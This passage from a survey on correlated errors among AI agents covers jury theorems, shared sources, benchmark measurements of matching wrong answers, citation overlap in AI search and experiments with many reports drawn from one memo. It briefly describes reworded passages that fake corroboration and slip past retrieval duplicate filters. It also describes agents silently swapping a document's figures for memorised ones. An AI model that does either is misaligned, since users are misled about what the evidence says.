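The same ceiling limits how confident anyone can be in a verdict. If guilt and innocence were initially equally likely, a unanimous "guilty" from an unlimited number of these jurors would raise the probability of guilt to only 90 percent. A court that required 95 percent could never convict on such evidence. Dietrich and List prove more generally that it may be impossible to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however large the jury is.

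In earlier models of correlated votes, some jurors followed an opinion leader, or jurors belonged to schools of thought. A larger group in these models would usually still approach certainty of being right, only more slowly. When jurors share all their evidence, however, the limit on the group's accuracy is lower. If agents all read the same press release, for example, that limit is the reliability of the press release.

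### Repeated readings of one root

Bara applies similar reasoning to AI agents that can produce reports cheaply and in any number. The starting point is a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. If reports derive only from a root, then

I(truth; reports) ≤ I(truth; root)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Agents can summarise, translate or criticise a press release as often as they like without adding anything about the cargo that was not in the release.

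A second report on the same underlying source may still be useful, because the first agent may have missed something. It is worthless only if it adds no information to the existing reports. Bara calls a report that adds nothing an epistemic Sybil, after the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a computer network pretends to be many participants.

How much a second reading adds depends on where the errors arise. In Bara's model, a document gives a figure whose error has variance σ², and each agent then makes its own reading error with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent of one another, the average of m readings has an error variance of

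σ² + ν²/m

The second term shrinks as agents are added, but the first stays the same. If σ² = ν² = 1, the error variance is 2 with one reading, 1.5 with two and 1.25 with four, and no number of readings can bring it below 1. Averaging one reading from each of two unrelated documents gives a variance of 1, so in this case a second document lowers the variance as much as an unlimited number of further readings of the first. The effective-votes formula gives the same answer, since ρ is σ²/(σ² + ν²) = 0.5 and the maximum is therefore 1/0.5 = 2 votes.

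Agents that run on the same model may also misread a document in the same way. Let γ be the correlation between their reading errors. The error variance then cannot fall below

σ² + γν²

If both variances are 1 and γ is 0.7, roughly the value Bara later measured for one small model, the floor on error variance is 1.7. A single reading has an error variance of 2, so even an unlimited number of readings would be little better. Changing the agents' prompts helps only if it changes the errors they make.

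### Why the reports alone are not enough

All these corrections require some knowledge of how the reports are related. Bara proves that the reports alone cannot provide this knowledge, using a simple case in which the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, each report is right 70 percent of the time, and two reports both say yes.

If the second report is a copy, it adds nothing, and the probability of yes is 0.70. If the reports are independent, it is

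0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49/0.58 ≈ 0.845

Whoever combines the reports sees the same two words in both cases, so any fixed rule must return the same probability. The best compromise is about 0.77, halfway between the two correct probabilities and wrong by about 0.07 in either case. Choosing the probability at random does not reduce the expected error. The difficulty would remain even if the developer knew exactly how accurate each report was, which Bara's proof assumes.

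A developer who knows how common copying is can be right on average. If half of all second reports are copies, the correct probability after two matching answers is 0.75. This is closer to the correct value for copies than to the one for independent reports, because copies always match while independent reports at this accuracy match only 58 percent of the time, which makes agreement a sign of copying. But 0.75 is still too high whenever the second report is a copy and too low whenever it is independent.

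Similar wording can also be a clue to copying. This is consistent with Bara's proof, which rules out only a method that works in every case using the reports' content alone.

### A model's parameters as a shared root

The data-processing inequality applies only if the agents add no information of their own. A language model adds a great deal, because its parameters, the numbers set during training, contain information about the world. Bara points out that a model told only to paraphrase a document may correct or supplement it with information learned in training.

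For example, suppose two agents run on the same model, which learned that an event happened in 1945. One agent reads a document that dates the event to 1944, and the other reads a document that dates it to 1946, but both report 1945 without mentioning the change. Their reports agree because of the model's memory, even though a provenance record would show two separate documents. The agents have improved on their sources if the event did happen in 1945, but otherwise both have replaced their evidence with the same mistake.

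The parameters are therefore another root shared by every agent that uses the model. Different models may still share a prior, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* notes that agents often also share preferences learned after pretraining.

This creates a problem for a route requirement. Listing a model's parameters as a root would make the requirement as strict as Raja's test, under which two agents on the same model version cannot corroborate each other. If the system left the parameters out, it could count a shared memory as two confirmations. Bara's answer is to state explicitly whether the parameters count as evidence for the task. His own experiments used fictional companies, so the model could not have memorized the correct figures.

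### What requiring agreement achieves

An agreement requirement makes the system abstain when two routes give different answers. Its effect on a yes-or-no question depends on the accuracy of the routes and on ρ. Let each route be right with probability a. If their errors were independent, both would be right with probability a². Correlation adds ρa(1 − a) to this, and it adds the same amount to the probability that both are wrong:

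P(both right) = a² + ρa(1 − a)

P(both wrong) = (1 − a)² + ρa(1 − a)

The system answers in either case, so the share of questions it answers is the sum of the two. Its accuracy on those questions is the first divided by that sum. The table gives the results per 100 questions for two routes that are each right 80 percent of the time.

| ρ | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
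| 0 | 64 | 4 | 32 | 94.1% |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.7% |
| 0.5 | 72 | 12 | 16 | 85.7% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

With independent routes, the system answers 68 of the 100 questions and cuts wrong answers from 20 to 4. It withholds the other 32 answers, and either route alone would have got half of those right. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the system answers 84 questions but gives three times as many wrong answers.

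More correlated routes agree more often, but their agreement is less reliable. A developer who saw only the rate of agreement could easily prefer the worse system. Two independent routes that are each right 90 percent of the time agree on 82 percent of questions. Two routes that are each right 80 percent of the time, with a correlation (ρ) of about 0.44, also agree on 82 percent. When they agree, the first pair is right 98.8 percent of the time and the second pair 86.6 percent.

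A developer who also knows how accurate each route is can calculate ρ from the disagreement rate. If each route is 80 percent accurate, independent routes should disagree on 32 percent of questions. If they disagree on only 16 percent, ρ is 0.5. Measuring accuracy requires some questions with known answers, but the developer can then track ρ on new questions without checking the answers.

Adding a third route also weakens a rule that requires two routes to agree. With only two possible answers, at least two of the three routes always agree, so the rule never leads to an abstention. It becomes ordinary majority voting, which is right 89.6 percent of the time if the routes are independent and each is right 80 percent of the time. To keep the rule as strict as before, the developer would have to require all three routes to agree.

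### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

These calculations all favour separate sources of evidence over repeated use of one. Philosophers of science call the general claim the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more than uniform evidence does. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found exceptions to it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*.

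They considered a source of unknown quality. With probability r it is reliable and always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. They then compared two positive reports from one such source with one positive report from each of two separate sources. The single source gives stronger support when

(1 − r)(1 − a) > 1/2

A second positive report from the same source can support a hypothesis more than one from a different source, but only if the source is probably unreliable and an unreliable source would seldom give a positive report. Suppose the hypothesis starts at 50 percent and the sources report on it directly. Each source has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source answers at random, giving a positive report 20 percent of the time. One positive report raises the hypothesis's probability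 to 69 percent. A second raises it to 84 percent if it comes from another source and to 88 percent if it comes from the same one. An unreliable source would give two positive reports only 4 percent of the time, so the repetition is a good sign that the source is reliable.

The result depends on the unreliable source making a fresh random choice for each report. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected to this assumption and modelled an unreliable source as biased, always erring in the same direction. With the same numbers, a second report from the same source is certain to match the first, so the probability stays at 69 percent. A report from a separate source still raises it to 84 percent.

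AI agents make both random and systematic errors. An agent may misplace a digit in one run but not the next, so asking it again can expose the error. A misprint in its document or a falsehood learned in training will usually recur. Consistent answers from one agent are therefore some evidence against random errors, but little evidence against the systematic errors that matter most when sources are shared.

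Some exceptions remained after Claveau's change. When he allowed sources to be partly independent, making them more independent sometimes weakened the support they gave, but only if each source had at most an 18 percent chance of being reliable.

Claveau and Grenier (2019), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then found exceptions for much better sources by considering a second kind of variety. Reports can differ in which consequence of the hypothesis they describe, as well as in their source. Bovens and Hartmann had already shown that a positive report about a second consequence can lower confidence in the hypothesis, and Claveau and Grenier confirmed that this also happens with biased sources.

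In a case that fits one of their numerical examples, an analyst thinks a firm has a 50 percent chance of being in financial trouble. Firms in trouble pay their suppliers late 33 percent of the time, and other firms do so 1 percent of the time. Finance directors resign at the same two rates. The analyst's source is 75 percent likely to be reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a one-in-three chance of reporting bad news regardless of the facts.

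When the source reports late payments, the probability of trouble rises to 79 percent, and it stays there if the source repeats the report. But if the source also reports that the finance director has resigned, the probability falls to 67 percent. Even a firm in trouble would show both signs only about 11 percent of the time, so the more likely explanation becomes that the source always reports bad news. The probability of this bias rises from 8 percent at the start to 39 percent after the report of late payments and 67 percent after the report of the resignation.

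Using separate sources for the two signs reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Claveau and Grenier found that testing one sign twice gave stronger support than testing two signs in 28 percent of the possible combinations of values when both reports came from one source, and in 18 percent when they came from separate sources. These percentages don't estimate how often the problem arises in practice. It can arise only if the sign's probability when the hypothesis is true and its probability when the hypothesis is false add up to less than 1.

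In this model, two fully separate sources always gave stronger support than one source reporting on the same consequence or consequences. Separate sources reporting on separate consequences also always gave stronger support than one source reporting twice on the same consequence. With partial independence, however, Claveau and Grenier found exceptions to the thesis even among sources that were probably reliable, and they concluded that it is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

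Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, point out that unreliable sources in the earlier models provide no relevant information at all. Real sources are seldom that bad. For instance, a news site that exaggerates a port's cargo will still usually report more for a busy port than for a quiet one.

For aggregation rules, the exceptions matter mainly when a second source provides evidence about something other than the answer itself. An official record and a ship log that both measure a port's cargo report on the same fact, and under the biased-source model they give stronger support together than two reports from either source alone. A story that the port has hired more dock workers concerns a different consequence of higher traffic, and it may add little if ports often handle more cargo without hiring anyone.

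### When a weaker route is worth more

The thesis compares sources of equal quality, but a developer often has to choose between a good source that the agents have already used and a worse one that they have not. Bara's formulas for numerical estimates give the break-even point. Suppose the first reading has an error variance of v. Averaging it with a second, equally good reading whose errors correlate with the first at ρ gives a variance of v(1 + ρ)/2. Combining it instead with an independent estimate of variance w, and weighting each by its precision, gives 1/(1/v + 1/w). The independent estimate is the better choice if

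w/v < (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 3, so an independent route is worth more than another reading even if its error variance is almost three times as large.

Yes-or-no questions allow a similar comparison. One way to score stated probabilities is to average their squared differences from the outcomes, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A single route that is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.16. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, adding another 80 percent reading at ρ = 0.5 lowers the score to 0.143. Adding an independent route that is right only 70 percent of the time lowers it by the same amount. The table gives the break-even points for other values of ρ.

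| ρ between two readings by the stronger route | Highest error variance for the weaker route, relative to the stronger | Lowest accuracy for the weaker route, if the stronger is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 58% |

The weaker route produces more disagreements, which matters if the system abstains whenever the routes give different answers. With an independent route that is 70 percent accurate, such a system would answer 62 percent of the questions and be right on 90 percent of those. With a second reading that is 80 percent accurate at ρ = 0.5, it would answer 84 percent and be right on 86 percent of those.

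When two routes disagree, a system can weight them by accuracy and give a probability instead of abstaining. For example, when a route that is 80 percent accurate disagrees with an independent one that is 70 percent accurate, the first is right 63 percent of the time. The system needs reasonable estimates of both accuracies. If it gives a weak route the same weight as a strong one, it can lose more accuracy than it gains from their independence, as Bugaud's family voting did on the questions about text in images.

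## Measurements of shared mistakes and shared sources among AI models

Researchers have estimated ρ in the formulas for correlated votes by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. But ρ does not show whether models that miss the same question also give the same wrong answer, so some researchers have measured that separately.

### How often wrong answers match

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards, which publish many models' results on a fixed set of questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same option on questions that both got wrong. They left out correct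 answers because two accurate models will agree on those anyway.

HELM's questions have four options, so if two models both answered a question wrong and chose at random, they would pick the same wrong answer one time in three. The average pair did so 60 percent of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair picked the same wrong answer 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent expected by chance. The rate was above chance for every pair on Hugging Face's leaderboard and for 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM.

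Agreement on wrong answers can easily exceed chance, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose people who don't know an answer pick one particular wrong option 70 percent of the time and each of the other two 15 percent of the time. Two of them would give the same answer on 53.5 percent of the questions they both got wrong, without having influenced each other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike.

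*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a higher figure. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This figure is averaged over questions, while Kim and colleagues' is averaged over pairs of models, so the two are not directly comparable. The paper also doesn't give the rate expected by chance.

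### What a vote among different models gains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Kohli used 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. On MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each question in these three datasets, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. On RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two AI responses.

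The average error correlation between judges on MNLI was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five votes were worth almost two, and at this correlation, adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 2.6.

Kohli then simulated a panel in which each judge kept its own error rates for easy, medium and hard questions but erred independently of the others.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Accuracy if judges erred independently | Best single judge |
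|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The panel scored 7 to 22 percentage points lower than the independent panel. It matched its best member on MNLI and did worse than its best member on the other three datasets.

Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI questions, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Unanimous independent judges would have been right about 99.98 percent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong label.

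Weighting the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using Dawid–Skene, a method that estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, but these closed at most 11 percent of the gap to independent voting. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, closed 20.6 percent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than plain majority voting on AlphaNLI. Rewording the instructions barely changed the effective number of votes, and asking for written reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

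The vote on Colombian law also did worse than the best model, scoring 84.3 percent against 90.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three other models also beat the vote. But the average model scored only 74.6 percent, so voting would still help a developer who couldn't tell which model was best. If the fifteen models had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

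At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. With four options per question, fifteen models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7 percent of the time. The researchers therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the group "knows" the answers but that voting fails to recover them.

Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* collected answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for rough estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91 across questions, so 30 answers were worth only 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, which makes 30 answers worth 1.65. None of the 4,928 mixtures of two to five models tested did significantly better than a team made up only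 of the most accurate model. The models had up to 72 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning turned off, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

### Whether different companies' models err differently

Developers often choose models from different companies in the hope that their errors will differ. In Kim and colleagues' data, when two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, but only by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 2.2 on HELM. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than company. Their regression implies that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same answer 60 percent of the time if both have average accuracy, and 74 percent if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average.

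Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the HELM questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Kohli found a similarly small difference. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes. Seven judges with the panel's average correlation would have been worth 2.09, so the best judges' errors were more correlated than average.

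In the Colombian data, Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That comparison includes correct answers, though, so accurate models would group together even if their errors were unrelated. Model family made a larger difference on Bugaud's image questions, but most of the correlation remained when the models came from different families.

Accuracy can matter more than diversity when a developer has to choose between them. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used models to rank applicants. Firms that used each AI company's latest model hired better-suited applicants than firms that picked models at random, even though the latest models ranked applicants more similarly.

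### How far AI search systems cite the same pages

Agents that search the web can also share errors because they read the same sources. Good measurements of this are lacking. Researchers have counted how often AI search systems cite the same pages or sites, but the studies described here do not trace those pages back to the original evidence or test whether systems that share a source also share mistakes.

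The usual measure of shared sources is the Jaccard index, the number of sources both systems cite divided by the number at least one of them cites. If two systems each cite ten pages and have two in common, the index is 2/18, or 0.11.

*Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the pages that ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and Copilot returned for ten prompts. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the 100 sites that Search GPT and Google's AI Overviews cited most often across many queries. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) made the same comparison for all the sites that Baidu's and Google's AI search systems cited.

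Other researchers sent the same request to one system several times. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) did this with each of three search systems. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) repeated one prompt ten times on a commercial agent that searches the web and writes long reports.

| Comparison | Items compared | Jaccard index | Source |
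|---|---|---|---|
| Four search systems, same prompt | Pages | 0.007 | *Scoring With the Engine* |
| One deep research system, repeated | Pages | Just over 0.01 | *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* |
| Baidu and Google, both in Chinese | Sites | 0.03 | *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* |
| Search GPT and AI Overviews | 100 most-cited sites | 0.24 | *Answer Bubbles* |
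| Gemini, repeated | Sites | 0.30 | *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* |
| SearchGPT, repeated | Sites | 0.40 | *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* |
| Perplexity, repeated | Sites | 0.50 | *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* |

These figures suggest that different systems rarely cite the same page. But the deep research system rarely cited the same page twice either, so low overlap between two systems does not show that they search differently. The result can also depend on whether researchers count pages or sites. An index of 0.24 between two lists of 100 sites means that the lists share about 39 sites. Wikipedia was the most-cited site for both Search GPT and AI Overviews.

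The comparison of four search systems is also very small. Its ten prompts yield 60 pairs of citation lists, and 52 of those pairs had no page in common. The researchers calculated that random choice would have produced an overlap index of 0.127, far above the 0.007 they observed. However, they drew the random choices only from pages that at least one of the four systems returned. That pool is far smaller than the web, so the calculation overstates how much overlap chance would produce.

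A larger audit by Grossman and colleagues covered 11,500 queries. According to the summary in *User First Intelligence* (2026), the average index between Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini was below 0.2, even though Google runs all three.

AI systems may rely on the same few pages for some topics even if their sources overlap little on average. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) concludes that AI search systems draw on a small set of shared sources when a question concerns a little-known entity. Agreement between agents may therefore be least informative on obscure topics, where users are also less likely to notice an error.

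Answers that cite different sites are also not necessarily independent. *Ask Again* (2026) compared ranked lists that ChatGPT produced for the same search query, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.82 when two answers cited the same sites and 0.77 when they cited different ones. Either the different sites contained much the same information, or the model took most of the list from memory. Different sites can repeat one another, as Zhao and colleagues found with Tencent's Yuanbao assistant.

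Models may also favour the same sources when choosing from the same set. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models and eight human experts chose up to ten papers from the same sets of 30, without knowing the papers' real authors. The leading models' lists overlapped with one another twice as much as expected by chance, but overlapped with the experts' lists only at about the chance level. Two agents with identical search results could therefore choose the same few pages, even without seeing each other's choices.

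### Why a correlation does not reveal its cause

Models may make the same mistake because a question is hard, because the answer key is wrong, because they learned the same falsehood in training, or because they read the same source. Any of these causes can produce the same value of ρ.

The models in the Colombian benchmark had no internet access or tools, so they could not have made the same mistakes by retrieving the same faulty page. But the benchmark's ten hardest questions illustrate several of the other causes. Two asked about a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and one concerned a court ruling that the researchers believe came too late for the models' training data. On two more, the correct option was "both" or "none of the above", which models tended to avoid. One question was faulty, with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

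A few errors in an answer key can create a large correlation between models' errors. Suppose two models err independently, but the key is wrong on 3 percent of questions and both models are marked wrong on all of those. The measured ρ will be only 0.04 if each model is right on 60 percent of the other questions, but 0.36 if each is right on 95 percent, because the faulty questions then make up a large share of each model's apparent errors. A flawed key could therefore contribute to the pattern that Kim and colleagues found, in which more accurate models seem to share more errors.

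A related problem is that Kohli's answer key consists of majority opinions, and the sample deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. When all nine judges were wrong on MNLI, 51 percent of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although this was the correct label for only 16.5 percent of the questions. The models may all define "contradiction" more broadly than the people who labelled the data. That would be a real dependence between the judges, but it would concern the meaning of "contradiction" more than any fact about the world.

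Researchers disagree most about how much of the correlation comes from hard questions. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, and found that it explained 6.8 percent of the panel's accuracy gap on MNLI, or 13.5 percent with a finer scale. By contrast, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found much less correlation when they reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They fitted a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and each AI model an ability, and measured only the agreement that these could not explain. For some pairs of AI models, the remaining correlation was slightly negative.

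The two analyses define difficulty differently, and each definition has a weakness. A question that people all agree on may still be hard for AI models, so Kohli's method can underestimate the role of difficulty. Jo and colleagues inferred difficulty from the AI models' own errors, so their method can misclassify a shared prior as difficulty. For instance, if every model learned the same wrong year for an event, a question about that year would look very difficult.

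Jo and colleagues demonstrated this weakness themselves. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared to err independently, but the correlation among them reappeared as other companies' models were added. They could not determine whether the models on HELM share errors beyond what difficulty explains. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, models grouped by developer and family rather than by subject, and they concluded that some of the dependence there is real.

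More elaborate statistics alone cannot establish whether models err independently. Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of agreement can arise from models that err independently, if each question has enough hidden characteristics that affect every model's chance of being right. Researchers therefore have to decide which characteristics to treat as ordinary difficulty and which as dependence.

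Changing one possible cause of errors at a time is more informative. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) rotated the order of the options in multiple-choice tests. Across 24 models, the largest pattern in the errors, apart from overall skill, followed the answer letters, not the question content. It came mainly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which tended to choose certain letters. Without the rotation, a researcher could have mistaken this pattern for a gap in knowledge.

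A developer who wants to improve the system needs to know why the models share mistakes, though the cause matters little for predicting how a vote among the same models will perform on similar questions. If the models lack a document, a search may supply it, and if they share a false belief, a reliable outside source may correct it. If they all read the same faulty page, they need a source with a different origin. If the answer key is wrong, the models may need no change.

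## Experiments with many reports drawn from one document

Benchmark results show that models make the same errors, but not how much of that overlap comes from a shared source. Bara tested this directly by controlling which document each agent read. He made more than 20,000 calls to language-model agents, nearly all on one small model, and varied the number of reports separately from the number of documents they came from. He combined the reports with formulas, so any overconfidence came from how a formula counted them and not from a model's judgement.

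### Estimating revenue from a memo

Each agent read a short memo about a fictional company and estimated the company's total revenue for a quarter. The memos never gave the total. They gave one business segment's revenue directly, another's as a percentage of that figure, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. For example, if segment A earned 200, segment B earned 60 percent as much, and segment C grew by 10 percent from 150, the total would be 200 + 120 + 165 = 485.

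A report could be wrong because the memo was wrong or because the agent misread it. The companies' true revenues varied around 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and Bara gave each memo a random error around the true figure with a standard deviation of 50. The agents' own errors were larger, with a standard deviation of about 71 on 100 companies set aside for calibration.

Bara also checked whether the model could guess the fictional companies' revenue without a memo. When he gave it only a company's name, its estimates had 5.1 times the error of always guessing the average and were only weakly related to the true revenue.

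### From one report to 32

Each formula started from the average revenue of 500, added the reports, and returned an estimate with a 95 percent interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95 percent of the time. Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true revenue. Coverage well below 0.95 means the intervals are too narrow.

Bara collected up to 32 reports on a single memo for each of 300 further companies. The coverage of a formula that treated the reports as independent fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.400 with 16 and 0.263 with 32.

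As the number of reports rose from 1 to 32, the interval narrowed from about 129 either side of the estimate to about 30, but Bara's published scores imply that the typical error rose from about 63 to 84. With one report, the formula gave 44 percent of the weight to the starting value of 500, which limited the effect of a bad reading. With 32 reports, that weight fell to 2 percent, so the estimate reflected any errors the reports shared.

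Bara compared this with a provenance-aware formula, which treats the memo's error as shared by all the reports and only the reading errors as separate. The formula's coverage stayed between 0.850 and 0.940.

He then kept the number of reports at 16 and spread them over 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 memos about the same company, each with its own error. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the formula that assumed independence and 0.860 for the provenance-aware one. The gap narrowed as the number of memos rose, and with 16 memos both formulas had coverage of 0.927. The typical error of the formula that assumed independence was about 83 with one memo and 23 with 16, but its interval was equally wide with one memo and with 16.

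The same model read all 16 memos, but its mistakes on one memo cannot have carried over much to the others. Arithmetic slips plausibly did not carry over, because each memo had different figures. A false belief about a company would have carried over, but the companies were fictional, which ruled this out.

### Agents that misread a memo in the same way

The provenance-aware formula was still overconfident because it assumed that each agent made its own separate reading errors. In fact, agents tended to misread a memo in the same way. The variance among answers to one memo was only 28 percent of the variance of the reading errors, which means that the reading errors had a correlation of 0.719. With this correlation included, the average of m reports has an error variance of

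σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m

where σ² is again the variance of the memo's error, ν² that of the reading errors and γ their correlation. With Bara's calibration values, this comes to about 6,191 + 1,435/m, so going from one report to 32 should cut the error variance by 18 percent. In the experiment it also fell by 18 percent, from 9,177 to 7,510. Independent reading errors would have produced a fall of 65 percent.

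The total error correlation between two reports on one memo is 0.81, which is higher than 0.719 because the reports also share the memo's error. At that correlation, 32 reports are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The table compares the three formulas when each combines 32 reports on one memo. The interval widths follow from Bara's formulas and calibration values.

| What the formula assumes | 95% interval | Coverage |
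|---|---|---|
| All reports are independent | ±30 | 0.263 |
| The memo's error is shared, reading errors are independent | ±90 | 0.850 |
| The memo's error is shared, reading errors are correlated | ±121 | 0.940 or higher |

Bara calls the corrected formula exploratory because he decided to test it only after the simpler one had failed. However, he estimated its values from the calibration companies alone, not from the results it was used to predict.

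The correlation of 0.719 comes from one small model on one type of problem, and other systems will have different correlations. The model was too unreliable at the arithmetic to meet a threshold Bara had set for his pilot. He also tried a larger model but rejected it because it had no setting for random variation between answers.

A more accurate model would not fix the overconfidence. If every agent read its memo perfectly, all 32 reports would be identical, and a formula that treated them as independent would still have coverage of only about 0.27.

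### Whether wording reveals a common source

The provenance-aware formulas require a record of which agent read which memo. A system without this record could try to infer from the reports' text which ones share a source. One method converts each report's explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It groups reports whose embeddings are close, averages each group, and treats the groups as independent.

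Bara tested this method on 200 companies with four reports each. The four reports came either from one memo or from four, and their explanations had either similar or different wording. To change the wording without affecting the estimates, Bara used a program to replace each explanation with a stock text about adding up three segments. In an earlier design, Bara used different prompts to vary the style, but this also changed the agents' accuracy.

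Changing the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Going from one memo to four raised it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A perfect method would have found three more groups with four memos than with one, and the same number when only the wording changed.

Changing the similarity threshold did not help. At every threshold, the method either merged at least 84.6 percent of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6 percent of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

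This test was unusually hard because the program wrote the stock texts without using the agents' explanations, so the texts contained no clue to which memo an agent had read. Bara presents the result as a stress test and does not claim that wording is this misleading in ordinary use. Real reports often contain names, figures and quotations that can reveal their source.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured how well such clues work in real news. They searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for pairs from different outlets that shared at least 60 percent of their five-word sequences. They found that 18.9 percent of the articles had such a near-copy. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the full collection and so left out many near-copies.

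The researchers classified 150 of the linked pairs, with an AI assistant drafting the labels. In 52 pairs, both outlets carried the same news-agency story, and in 40 they had the same owner. Another 27 were false matches, caused by standard text such as login notices.

A check for matching five-word sequences detected 92 percent of lightly edited reprints, but none of 600 rewrites by three language models. Even 92 percent is too low when there are many copies. If a claim appears in ten lightly edited copies, the chance that at least one escapes detection is 57 percent. A rule that requires two separate sources would then accept the claim, because the missed copy would count as a second source.

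Rewriting an article usually changes its phrases more than its names and numbers. Metales and colleagues therefore calculated the share of names, dates, figures and quotations in the later article that did not appear in the earlier one. They flagged the later article as a copy if this share was below 40 percent.

| Pair of articles | Flagged as copies |
|---|---|
| An original and a language model's rewrite | 81–91% |
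| An original and a rewrite with invented details | 74% |
| Two published articles that used the same source | 17% |
| Two independent articles about the same event | 1% |

The test detects most machine-made paraphrases but misses most ordinary cases of shared sourcing. Journalists who rewrite an agency story or press release usually add names and figures of their own, which makes the article look independent. The test also doesn't show whether two articles agree, since "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same name.

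Deliberate rewording is also a problem for systems that retrieve documents. According to Bara's summary of a 2026 paper by Lee and Kim, passages with varied wording can create false corroboration and evade filters for near-duplicates.

### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Two sources may arrive at the same correct answer independently, but if they make the same unusual mistake, one has probably copied the other. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses this idea to detect copying between data sources. Its example has five sources that list where five computer scientists work.

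| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
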